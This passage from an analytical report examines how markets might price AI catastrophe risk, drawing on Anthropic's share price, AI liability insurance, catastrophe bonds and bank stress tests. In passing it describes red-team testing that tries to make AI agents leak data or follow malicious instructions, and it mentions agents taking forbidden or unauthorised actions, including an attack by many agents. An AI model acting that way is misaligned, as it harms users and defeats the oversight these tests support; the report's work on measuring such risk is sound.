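Once the damage exceeds $1 trillion, a bigger disaster would not increase the shareholders' losses. Those losses would also depend on how much of the harm the courts hold the developer liable for, and on whether its customers leave, which they might do after a much smaller disaster.

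A catastrophe bond has a similar limit because investors can lose only their principal. But the bond pays out only if a specified event occurs, so its price mostly reflects how likely investors think that event is, whereas a share price also reflects everything else that affects the company's profits.

A standard formula for valuing a growing company shows the difficulty. If the company survives each year with a fixed probability, its value is approximately

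V = D / (r + p − g)

- D is the cash that the company will generate for shareholders next year.
- r is the yearly return that investors demand.
- p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless.
- g is the yearly growth in cash if no catastrophe happens.

The examples below use invented numbers, with D at $50 billion and r at 10%.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe (p) | Yearly growth (g) | Value of the company |
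|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | $1,000 billion |
| 2% | 7% | $1,000 billion |
| 4% | 9% | $1,000 billion |
| 4% | 7% | $714 billion |

The first three companies have the same price even though the third is four times as likely as the first to suffer a catastrophe. An outsider who sees only the price cannot separate p from g. The risk matters to shareholders, since raising it from 2% to 4% with growth unchanged cuts the company's value by 29%, but a two-point fall in expected growth would reduce it just as much.

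Anthropic's future growth is very uncertain. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, according to Outlook India, and its third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic says it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates. Small changes in investors' guesses about growth over the next decade could easily hide a change in the risk of a catastrophe.

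Anthropic's first trade, at $111.50, was 34% above the offer price. Starting from the second row of the table, the formula gives a rise that large if p falls by 1.3 percentage points. Investors are unlikely to have learned overnight that Anthropic was that much safer. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that, on the day of pricing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless.

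Professional analysts also had more to say about profits. Before the offering, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, testing and monitoring. On the day of the debut, Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan compared the offer price with the firm's fair value estimate of $92. The uncertainties he described to The National were growth, the cost of running the models, and competition. The $92 estimate may account for catastrophe risk, but outsiders cannot see how much that risk affects it.

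An investor might instead watch how the shares move in the hour after a specific incident. This would remove some of the noise, because expectations of growth seldom change much in that time. The price change would still reflect the effect on Anthropic's profits, which might bear little relation to the harm victims suffered. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and stricter rules for the whole industry. Its shares could therefore fall because of a rival's failure, or rise if customers switched to Claude.

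Anthropic's ordinary bonds avoid part of the problem, since bondholders do not share in growth beyond what the company needs to repay them. Mowshowitz reports that the bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that the company's junior debt seems to yield around 8.5%. But Anthropic could also default without a catastrophe, if its revenue fell short of its computing commitments. Mowshowitz adds that shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. No traded security can usefully price that outcome, because nobody would be left to be paid.

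Shareholders also have little power to demand better information. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. An insurer, by contrast, can refuse to sell a policy until the company answers its questions.

### What insurers ask in private

An insurance applicant gives information to an insurer that is deciding whether to risk its own money. The insurer can ask follow-up questions, inspect raw test results and offer different terms to different applicants, and none of this has to become public.

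Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulation tests, which measure how likely a system is to make errors. The report calls this a de facto audit of the technology. The terms of AI policies, as Bloomberg Law describes them, also indicate what else an insurer has to find out:

- Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The insurer needs a list of models and versions, and a description of what each one does.
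- Some exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. The insurer needs to know what the applicant's staff understand about the system and who is responsible for it.
- Losses from agents depend on what the agents can reach. The insurer has reason to ask about permissions, monitoring and the decisions that need a person's approval.

These questions suit a company that uses AI in its customer service better than a frontier developer. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". A black-box exclusion, read strictly, might remove most of the cover a frontier developer wanted. A policy for one declared model would also be out of date when the developer released the next. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check whether the policy covers systems they deploy later in its term.

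The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to standardise much of this work. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the company, which has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. AIUC maintains AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor examines a company's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by leaking data or following malicious instructions. A certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests take place at least quarterly.

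If a company changes its agent the day after a quarterly test, the change goes untested for about three months, compared with about a year under annual audits. An insurer could also compare four sets of results over a one-year policy to see whether failures were becoming more common.

Such tests can measure frequent failures much more easily than rare ones. If testers make 1,000 attempts to break an agent and none succeeds, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an agent facing a million comparable attempts a year might fail 3,000 times. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in ten million attempts, testers would need about 30 million attempts without a failure. A certificate based on a few thousand tests can therefore help insurers price the risk of leaked records and bad refunds, but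 it provides almost no information about the risk of a catastrophe.

Trout, who works for AIUC, is lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the main industry blueprint for insuring AI agents. He argues that insurers assess risks carefully because they pay for their mistakes. This applies to AIUC only to the extent that it bears losses itself. If Lloyd's insurers carried all the risk while AIUC earned a fee for each policy, AIUC would have more reason to approve applicants.

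### How much cover is available

Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of $50 million. Anthropic earned that much about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026, and the limit is less than 0.04% of its cash and short-term investments. The company could easily cover a $50 million loss itself, but it might still buy a policy to show that an outside insurer had examined its systems and was willing to bear some of the risk. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors.

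An insurer's willingness to cover a developer is limited evidence that the developer's risk is low, because the insurer might cover a very risky developer if the premium was high enough. An insurer that charges $2 million for $50 million of cover breaks even, before expenses, if the yearly chance of a full payout is 4%. Outsiders could calculate that chance if they knew the premium, but they usually know only that a policy exists.

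Large developers apparently want far more cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of insurance, but that nobody sells it. He has an interest in describing strong demand, but Anthropic's prospectus partly supports his claim that this cover is unavailable. According to National Law Review, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, or at all.

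Most existing cover for AI losses is unintentional. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents.

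RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, examines AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and the policy documents that insurers file with state regulators. It sorts insurers' responses to AI into exclusions, amendments to existing policies, explicit cover and silence. Misinformation was the most common kind of incident, but most lawsuits concerned intellectual property, which makes it harder to predict insurance claims from incident counts.

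RAND also identified five ways AI could cause accumulation losses, where many policies have to pay out at once. An insurer can face such losses even if each policy is small, because the same event may lead to claims under cyber, liability and other types of insurance.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states, or about 48 per state, according to a review of state insurance filings cited by Bloomberg Law. This is the best available count, but it probably overstates how many separate decisions insurers made. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to a spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times. Filing an exclusion also doesn't commit an insurer to using it.

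State filings also do not cover much of the market that matters to frontier developers. RAND studied filings from the admitted market, meaning insurers licensed by the states where they sell. Large and unusual risks often go to specialist insurers outside that market, including those at Lloyd's, which generally do not have to file policy wording for approval. A frontier developer's terms are therefore likely to be in private contracts.

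Some in the industry oppose exclusions. Nick Studer, head of the insurance brokerage at Marsh, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and Marsh plans to advise clients to use other insurers if theirs imposes exclusions. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but it has enough clients for the threat to matter.

### Information, capital or correlated losses?

Insurers that exclude AI may be preparing to sell the cover separately at a price that reflects the risk, rather than leaving the market. National Law Review points out that cyber insurance went through a similar stage. Ordinary policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, insurers then excluded them, and a separate market developed.

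Lack of information looks like a large part of the problem in insuring ordinary errors by a single company's AI. Insurers offer cover when they can test a declared system and avoid systems nobody can explain. Better disclosure should help them charge careful companies less and raise coverage limits.

A general shortage of capital is a less convincing explanation for exclusions. Reinsurers hold a record $800 billion, and insurers are competing to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls their biggest opportunity ever. They evidently have money for AI risks they know how to assess, although Studer thinks there is too little capacity even for the building boom. Capital does limit cover for the largest catastrophes, however much information developers disclose, because a $10 trillion loss would be more than twelve times reinsurers' entire capital.

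Insurers also worry about small policies, probably because a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims on all of them at once.

An example shows how much less disclosure achieves in that situation. An insurer has 200 policies with limits of $5 million each, or $1 billion in total. It estimates a 2% yearly chance of a full claim on each policy, and lowers that estimate to 1% after seeing good disclosures. The insurer holds enough money to pay claims in all but one year in 1,000, and that money has to earn an extra 8% a year. In the first column, the policyholders' systems fail independently. In the second, they all depend on one model and fail together.

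| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly claims before disclosure | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly claims after disclosure | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money held before disclosure | $55 million | $1,000 million |
| Money held after disclosure | $40 million | $1,000 million |
| Total premium needed before disclosure | $24.4 million | $100 million |
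| Total premium needed after disclosure | $13.2 million | $90 million |

The premium is expected claims plus the 8% return, excluding other expenses. Disclosure halves expected claims in both columns. It lowers the premium by 46% when failures are independent, but by only 10% when they share a cause, because the insurer then still needs the full $1 billion in case the model fails.

A catastrophe bond also needs the full $1 billion, but it can divide the risk among many investors, each holding a small share. If they accepted an extra return of 4% instead of 8%, the yearly cost in the second column would fall to $60 million before disclosure and $50 million after it. In this example, spreading the risk saves four times as much as disclosing more about it. Investors would accept the lower return only if they believed that an AI catastrophe would not also damage the rest of their portfolios,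 and they could not determine that from more information about one developer's safeguards.

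## How investors price hurricane, cyber and pandemic bonds

Investors have priced hurricane bonds since the 1990s using weather records, building data and competing computer models. They had far less information when insurers began selling cyber bonds in 2023. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, had a trigger that anyone could track using public figures, and paid out during COVID-19.

### What the buyers of a hurricane bond receive

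The offering circular for a hurricane bond defines the covered storms, the territory, the trigger and the rules for the collateral. It also contains the modelling firm's results, mainly the expected loss, the probability of first loss (the yearly chance that investors lose anything) and the probability of exhaustion (the yearly chance that they lose everything). A regular sponsor can issue several bonds under one circular. Braun (2012) says in *Determinants of the cat bond spread at issuance* that investors welcome this as a sign of experience.

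Most of these bonds are sold under Rule 144A, which allows only large institutions to buy them. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, puts the threshold at roughly $100 million of assets owned or managed. The rule exempts the sponsor from the standard disclosures of a public offering, so the sponsor and buyers can agree on what information the buyers get.

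Everyone else has to piece the facts together. Braun, for example, assembled data on 402 bonds issued between 1997 and 2011 from trade notes, a deal directory, rating reports and brokers' research. He dropped 33 because important details were missing, and he could only occasionally find out which firm had modelled a bond.

### From a list of buildings to an expected loss

Braun describes how a modelling firm works:

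1. It simulates thousands of possible hurricanes, each with its own wind speeds and probability.
2. It lays each storm over a database of the buildings in its path.
3. It estimates the damage to each building from its materials, age and size.
4. It converts the damage into insured losses, using property values and the terms of the insurance policies.
5. It applies the bond's trigger to those losses to find out how much investors would lose.

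Suppose a $100 million bond covers an insurer's losses from a single hurricane between $500 million and $600 million, and a modeling firm simulates 10,000 years. In 170 of those years, the worst hurricane costs the insurer more than $600 million, and investors lose everything. In another 60, it costs between $500 million and $600 million, and investors lose half their money on average. The probability of first loss is 2.3%, the probability of exhaustion is 1.7%, and the expected loss is (170 × 100% + 60 × 50%) / 10,000 = 2%.

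A modest error in the damage estimates can cause a large error in the expected loss. In this example, the chance of a loss greater than x is roughly proportional to x^(−1.7). If the firm raises its damage estimate for every hurricane by 50%, the chance of passing any given threshold roughly doubles (1.5^1.7 ≈ 2), and the expected loss rises from 2% to about 4%.

### How investors check the number

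The Global Risk Institute's *CAT Bond* warns that investors who do not trust a bond's risk model will demand a higher spread. According to Artemis' *AIR Worldwide dominates catastrophe bond risk modelling in 2011*, investors commonly have access to the software of all the major modelling firms. If a bond has an industry-loss trigger, they can run another firm's model on an estimate of all the buildings the industry insures and compare the results.

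An indemnity trigger makes a bond harder for investors to price, because the loss depends on the sponsor's own list of insured properties. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) argues that investors cannot compute the risk or the price independently. It proposes a bond for German windstorms with a formula that would let the sponsor and investors calculate the price from the same loss model. Its argument could hold even if investors commonly have the modeling software, because they may rarely have all the inputs.

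Investors also price in the hurricane season, whose timing they know without any disclosure from sponsors. A hurricane bond is riskier in August than in January, and Herrmann (2021) finds that the season accounts for up to 47% of the fluctuations in hurricane bond spreads. Storm frequencies can also be inferred from market prices.

### How much of the price the expected loss explains

Braun (2016), in *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds*, examined 466 bonds issued between 1997 and 2012 and found that expected loss influenced the spread most. The spread also depended on the covered territory, the sponsor, reinsurance prices at the time, and the spread on similarly rated corporate bonds. Bonds covering the United States paid more because investors already held so much American risk, and well-respected sponsors paid less.

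Expected loss still accounts for less than half of the spread investors receive. *Machine learning models for predicting catastrophe bond coupons using climate data* (2025) covers 734 bonds issued between 1997 and 2020, with an average expected loss of 2.5% and an average spread of 7.7%. The remaining 5.2 percentage points are about 2.1 times the expected loss, a ratio known as the risk multiple.

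In the same data, expected loss varies between bonds with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the spread varies with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. In a simple regression, expected loss therefore explains a share of the variation in spreads equal to (b × 2.5 / 5.1)², where b is the number of points the spread rises for each extra point of expected loss.

| Rise in spread per point of expected loss (b) | Share of variation explained |
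|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 54% |
| 2 | 96% |

The first row shows the result if investors wanted compensation only for average losses. They usually want more for riskier bonds, so the true share is probably well above a quarter.

*A random forest based approach for predicting spreads in the primary catastrophe bond market* (2020) tested whether everything in the offering circular is equally useful for predicting the spread, using all non-life catastrophe bonds issued between December 2009 and May 2018. A random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, predicted spreads at least as well as linear regression and lost less accuracy when the researchers removed several inputs. This suggests that many items in the circular overlap, and that a longer document would not necessarily give investors much more information about the price.

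Indemnity triggers leave investors more dependent on the sponsor than other triggers do, so they offer a rough test of what investors charge for missing information. Braun's 2012 analysis of 356 bonds found no significant effect of the trigger on the spread. *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds* reports that earlier research was divided, with one study finding no effect and another finding that indemnity bonds paid more. Any penalty for opacity seems to be small. But sponsors choose their triggers, and those with good reputations may be the ones able to sell indemnity bonds cheaply. An unknown AI developer might not get the same treatment.

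### When a modelling firm doubled the risk

On 28 February 2011, the modelling firm RMS released a new version of its US hurricane model. Its estimate of the industry's once-in-a-century hurricane loss rose from $120 billion to $180 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Bermuda players see big potential upside of massive cat losses* (2011). RMS now expected stronger winds inland, more fragile buildings and greater damage from storm surges. *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) reports that the expected loss on hurricane bonds doubled on average. Nakada was an RMS executive with an interest in defending the new model, but the doubling fits the arithmetic of the example above.

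The RMS model change altered the risk estimate but not the weather or the bonds, so it came close to isolating how investors respond to a new estimate. Rating agencies responded quickly. Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011) reports that Standard & Poor's put 17 bonds covering US hurricanes under review, but did not plan to review bonds modelled by the rival firms AIR and EQECAT. S&P later downgraded 11. Nakada complained that two identical bonds could now have different ratings because their sponsors had hired different modelling firms.

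Aon Benfield's *Reinsurance Market Outlook* (2011) found that prices of RMS-modelled hurricane bonds had fallen only slightly by September and that the downgrades had no material effect. Before the revision, the market's rule of thumb was a spread of twice the expected loss plus five percentage points. The table applies this rule to a bond with an expected loss of 1% under the old model.

| | Expected loss | Spread | Risk multiple |
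|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old rule | 1% | 7% | 6 |
| New model, old rule | 2% | 9% | 3.5 |
| New model, unchanged market price | 2% | 7% | 2.5 |

Nakada offers two explanations. First, many users had thought the old model's results were too low and had been adding their own margin, so they learned little from the new version. Second, spreads already included a cushion for model error. By his calculation, an investor with a diversified portfolio needed a spread of only 6% on a bond with a 2% expected loss, and the market was paying 7%.

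Investors may also just have been slow to respond to the new RMS model. An executive at the reinsurer Aspen estimated that fewer than a quarter of the insurers using RMS had built it into their calculations by August, according to PropertyCasualty360. In September, the fund manager John Seo predicted that spreads on new hurricane bonds could rise by 15% to 25% (Insurance Insider ILS, *ILS prices could rise 15% on Hurricane RMS*, 2011). That would raise a 7% spread to between 8.1% and 8.8%, most of the way to the 9% in the second row.

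Sponsors could also respond by hiring a different modelling firm. RMS had modelled nearly a third of the US hurricane bonds then outstanding. Artemis reports that in the rest of 2011, after the revision, RMS modelled one catastrophe bond and one life insurance deal, while AIR took part in 16 transactions and EQECAT in three. A rival's model would not necessarily give a lower estimate. AIR had revised its own model in 2010, and the broker Guy Carpenter found that its clients' modelled average yearly losses changed by between −21% and +62%. But a sponsor could see the results before deciding which firm's figure to put in the circular.

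New bonds modelled by RMS's rivals sold easily at the usual multiples of the expected losses those firms had calculated. Investors therefore neither adopted RMS's estimate nor used it to mark down its rivals' bonds. Nakada concludes that investors trusted the models to rank bonds by risk but used something else, perhaps intuition or conservatism, to set the overall level of spreads. Investors thus had a kind of independent view of price, though nobody could have audited it.

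### Cyber bonds

A cyber catastrophe bond covers an insurer against many claims from one computer incident, such as a widespread attack or the failure of a major cloud provider. Pain lists the following deals.

| Date | Sponsor and bond | Size | Term | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2023 | Beazley, Cairney | $81.5 million | 1 year | Indemnity |
| November 2023 | AXIS, Long Walk Re | $75 million | 2 years | Indemnity |
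| December 2023 | Chubb, East Lane Re VII | $150 million | 2 years | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $140 million | 2 years | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re, Matterhorn Re | $50 million | 2 years | Industry loss |
| April 2024 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re | $13.75 million | 1 year | Length of cloud outages |
| May 2024 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $160 million | 2.5 years | Indemnity |
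| September 2024 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $210 million | 3 years | Indemnity |

(The Cairney figure is Beazley's own. A table in Pain's report has $71.5 million.)

Beazley spent years preparing Cairney, a private bond, and let investors help design it. Much of the work was teaching them about cyber insurance. Some believed, for example, that it would pay for an attack on critical national infrastructure, which most policies exclude. Beazley also had to persuade investors that it chose its customers carefully.

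For PoleStar Re, Beazley gave its detailed underwriting data to two specialist modelling firms and let investors see both sets of results, which sponsors rarely do with property bonds. This arrangement could suit an AI developer because the modelling firms would read the confidential records and investors would receive two estimates to compare. Both estimates would share any error in the records, but a mistake in one firm's method would be easier to spot.

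Despite this help, the first cyber bonds were expensive, with an average multiple of more than 8, compared with about 4 for other hard-to-model risks such as meteorites and volcanoes. Pain seems to use the traders' definition of the multiple. For a $140 million bond with an expected loss of 1.25%, a multiple of 8 costs the sponsor $14 million a year, and a multiple of 4 costs $7 million.

Pain calls part of the difference a novelty premium, the extra return that investors want for buying something unfamiliar. His evidence includes interviews at about 25 organisations, among them investors who manage around 40% of the market for insurance-linked securities. Investors also worried that they could not resell the bonds easily, and that a severe cyber event would damage the rest of their portfolios.

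A multiple may also be high because investors think the risk is greater than the modelling firm does. If the firm estimates an expected loss of 1.25% and investors privately think it is 2.5%, a 10% spread is eight times the firm's estimate but only four times the investors'. An outsider cannot tell from the price whether investors dislike the risk or doubt the model.

Investors do not always demand a much higher return for covering a new type of risk. The first two dedicated wildfire bonds, in late 2018, paid only slightly more than other bonds with similar expected losses. Pain suggests that investors thought they understood the physical causes of wildfire losses. One of those bonds, Cal Phoenix Re, covered the liability of the Californian utility PG&E. PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire that November, and investors lost all $200 million. A single loss cannot show that the price was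 wrong, but a familiar hazard and a respectable model had evidently made investors comfortable with the risk.

A few lead investors bought most of each cyber bond, so only a handful of people set the prices. The sponsors may also have paid more than the protection was worth to them in order to open a market they could use again. A developer selling the first AI bond might overpay too, especially if it wanted to reassure regulators.

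Cyber bonds have remained a small part of the catastrophe bond market. The two sold under Rule 144A in 2024 raised $370 million, about 2% of the $17.2 billion of Rule 144A catastrophe bonds that *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) reports for that year. *Multi-Trigger Crypto CAT Bonds with On-Chain Settlement* (2026) refers to a $300 million cyber bond from Beazley through PoleStar Re. This bond matches no deal in Pain's table, so it was probably issued later, and it would be larger than any listed there. The four cyber bonds from late 2023, worth $415 million, were due to mature around the end of 2025, so much of the more recent issuance may have replaced old cover.

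### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Pain judged that the insured losses were unlikely to trigger any of the recent cyber bonds. Investors still learned from the outage which parts of their contracts they had misunderstood.

Some investors had reportedly not realised that an accident could trigger the bonds. Investors were also unsure whether the bonds would count business interruption losses that companies had insured under other kinds of policy. These investors had seen one or perhaps two modelled expected losses without knowing which events were included, so they could hardly have formed an independent view of the price.

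Bond prices are a weak guide to how much the outage mattered. The first PoleStar Re bond had about 17 months left. If investors had responded by raising their estimate of the annual expected loss by a full percentage point, the fair price would have dropped by about $1.40 per $100 of principal. Few of these bonds trade, so a dealer's quote could easily fail to reflect a change of that size.

New sales are better evidence, since investors had to commit money. Two months after the outage, Beazley sold the largest and longest bond in Pain's table, on terms similar to those of its first PoleStar Re bond. Pain also wrote in December 2024 that three of the first four Rule 144A cyber bonds had traded above face value since issue. The outage evidently did not deter investors. They may have been reassured that such a large incident had cost insurers so little, or assumed that the next one would be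 similar.

Unclear event definitions were a problem well before the outage. Cyber policies differ in the incidents they cover, the period over which losses count as one event, and the wording of exclusions for war and critical infrastructure. An insurer may exclude government-directed attacks, but it can be hard to prove who directed one. Losses from slow-spreading ransomware are harder to assign to a single event than losses from a cloud outage with a clear start and finish. Pain describes the differences between policies as a major deterrent to investors.

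AI bonds would raise these disputes and new ones. A contract would have to state whether an attack by many agents, like the one on Hugging Face, is one event or several, and what counts as authorisation. Standard definitions would settle both questions, and developers could agree on them without revealing any secrets. Publishing more test results would not settle either question.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

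In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise money for poor countries facing an epidemic, and arranged $105 million of similar cover through swaps. Japan and Germany paid most of the cost of the premiums. The bonds came in two classes:

- Class A raised $225 million, paid 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate and covered influenza and coronaviruses.
- Class B raised $95 million, paid 11.1 points over the benchmark and covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases.

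AIR modelled the risk. The trigger relied mainly on official counts of cases and deaths, so anyone with the prospectus could follow an outbreak's progress towards a payout. But the prospectus was 386 pages long and set several conditions. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, deaths had to exceed set numbers, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases in the countries eligible for help still had to be growing fast enough.

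An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the pandemic bonds, because very few of the deaths happened in other countries. Separate donor money paid for some of the response. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in 2019 that the bonds served investors better than the countries they were meant to help.

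The first reports of COVID-19 reached the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019. The 12-week wait ended on 24 March 2020, almost two weeks after the organisation had described the outbreak as a pandemic. The growth condition then delayed the payout until 17 April, when AIR confirmed that cases had met it. Class B holders lost all of their $95 million, and Class A holders lost a sixth of their principal. Including the swaps, the payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

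A waiting period protects investors from paying for an outbreak that soon fades, but an infection that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. By the time the money arrived, a few million dollars could no longer do much to contain the disease. The growth condition also depended on testing, so a country with few test kits could have a fast-growing epidemic while its official case count stayed flat.

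The pandemic bond payout followed the published rules, and nobody had to rely on the World Bank for the numbers, but the rules were poorly chosen. A public trigger for AI catastrophes could fail in the same way if it required, say, a confirmed death toll in two countries before releasing money to shut down a runaway system. Independent experts could have tested the pandemic trigger against past outbreaks to see when each payout would have arrived. They could test an AI trigger the same way against the incidents of 2026, if developers disclosed the dates.

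### Where AI differs

The table compares what investors could rely on in each market.

| Hazard | Can investors observe it without the sponsor? | Rival models | Can the sponsor change the chance of a disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Yes, from weather records | Three main firms in 2011 | No, but it can change its own losses |
| Cyber | Partly, since outages are public but insured losses are not | A few specialist firms | Slightly, through the security it demands from customers |
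| Pandemic | Yes, from official counts | AIR's model in the offering | Hardly at all |
| Frontier AI | Mostly not | None in established use | Yes |

Public records let investors challenge a sponsor's risk estimates. If a hurricane insurer underestimated how often storms hit Florida, investors could check the estimate against more than a century of weather records. They have no such public record for checking an AI developer's count of its agents' forbidden actions.

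Rival models would also take time to develop. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to write formal AI catastrophe scenarios, covering dangers such as the failure of a shared supplier or of many interacting agents. Until these exist, investors will be unable to compare models of AI risk as they compare AIR's model with RMS's. Hurricane modellers had decades of data and well-understood physics, yet one firm's revision still doubled the average expected loss. Two early AI models could easily differ by a factor of ten. If both firms had worked from the same confidential records, investors would learn something from the difference, because it would reflect the firms' assumptions about the risk rather than their access to the company.

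The sponsor's influence on the hazard is the hardest difference to deal with. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways an insurer can limit moral hazard, such as leaving the customer with part of the loss, monitoring its behaviour, tying cover to safety standards and refusing claims after gross negligence.

Bondholders can copy only some of the ways insurers discourage carelessness. A bond could pay 80% of the losses above its threshold and leave the developer to bear the other 20%. It could also require a safety standard and let investors keep their money if an auditor found that the developer had abandoned the standard. This condition would make the bond safer for investors but less reliable for victims, who would lose compensation when the developer had behaved worst. PG&E's bond is a closer precedent for a developer than a hurricane bond, because the utility's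 maintenance of its power lines affected the chance of a fire.

### What disclosure contributed to the price

Disclosure helped investors rank hurricane bonds against one another. They needed the sponsor's exposure data and the trigger to work out why one bond deserved a higher spread. The general level of spreads depended largely on other factors, including the price of reinsurance, corporate bond spreads and how much American risk investors already held. The response to RMS's revision is consistent with this, because one firm's estimate of the absolute risk doubled while the price of a typical bond stayed about the same.

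In the cyber market, by contrast, disclosure made the sale possible. Investors bought after Beazley explained the policies and showed them two firms' results, but they still demanded about twice the multiple they accepted on other hard-to-model risks. It is hard to say how much higher the price would have been without that disclosure. The confusion after the CrowdStrike outage suggests that clearer event definitions might have helped as much as more data.

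The World Bank's public rules let outsiders verify the payout, but investors still needed AIR's model or one of their own to estimate how often a pandemic would meet every condition, and from that the expected loss. Easy verification reduces the risk of a dispute, so investors may accept a slightly lower spread.

Investors in AI bonds could probably rank developers by risk before they could estimate the true probability of a catastrophe. If five developers all reported unauthorised actions from the same test, under the same scoring rules, investors could charge the worst performer more than the best. The overall level of spreads would depend on how much investors distrusted the whole exercise, and the cyber bonds suggest that their distrust would be high at first. A developer could therefore disclose everything investors asked for, rank best among its rivals and still find the cover too expensive.

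## Bank stress tests and credit ratings as public measures of risk

The Federal Reserve tests large US banks against a hypothetical recession and publishes how each would fare. A regulator could similarly examine frontier developers' confidential material, put every company through the same test and publish a score for each. Bank shares trade every day, so researchers can measure how much investors learn from the stress test results.

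### From an imaginary recession to a published result

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve writes a scenario and estimates each bank's revenue, losses and capital over the following two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a hypothetical recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets and $120 billion of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. In the stress test's scenario, the bank earns $30 billion and loses $70 billion, so its capital falls to $80 billion. Its capital ratio falls from 12% to 8%, still above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%. The Fed uses the four-point drop to help set the stress capital buffer, the extra capital that the bank must hold in normal times.

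Bank stress tests show the public each bank's projected losses by type of loan, its revenue and its capital ratios, but not the individual loans. An AI regulator could similarly publish how often each developer's agents broke the rules in a common test without releasing the transcripts.

A stress test result is an estimate of what a bank would lose if a hypothetical recession happened. The Fed does not say how likely that recession is, and it warns that its scenarios are not forecasts. A similar AI score would also leave out the likelihood of the scenario, so investors could use it to compare developers but not to calculate an expected loss.

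### What investors learned in 2009

The first US stress test took place during a financial panic. Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time and is now a Fed governor, describes it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence in the banks.

The test covered 19 companies that together held about two-thirds of US banking assets. Each estimated its own losses, and supervisors then challenged the estimates, asked for more confidential information and made their own projections. Examining all the banks at once helped supervisors spot implausible claims. They found that ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in new capital. The government promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

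Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied the 18 tested companies with listed shares. They used pre-crisis data to estimate how each share normally moved with an index of financial companies, then measured how far its actual return differed from the expected return over three days around each of four events. The table gives the average differences, weighted by the banks' market value.

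| Event in 2009 | Banks that needed capital | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| February: government announces the test | +1.2% | −0.4% |
| Late February: government explains how it will use the results | +16.8% | −0.1% |
| April: Fed publishes its method | +2.4% | +0.5% |
| May: Fed publishes the results | +10.1% | −2.2% |

The biggest share-price movement came more than two months before the results, when the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, indicated that the government would not use the test to nationalise banks and the Treasury published its terms for supplying capital. This was good news only for banks that investors expected to fall short. Those banks' shares rose and the others' did not, so investors must already have had a good idea of which banks would fall short. Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog, adds that the two groups' share prices had diverged before the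 government announced the test.

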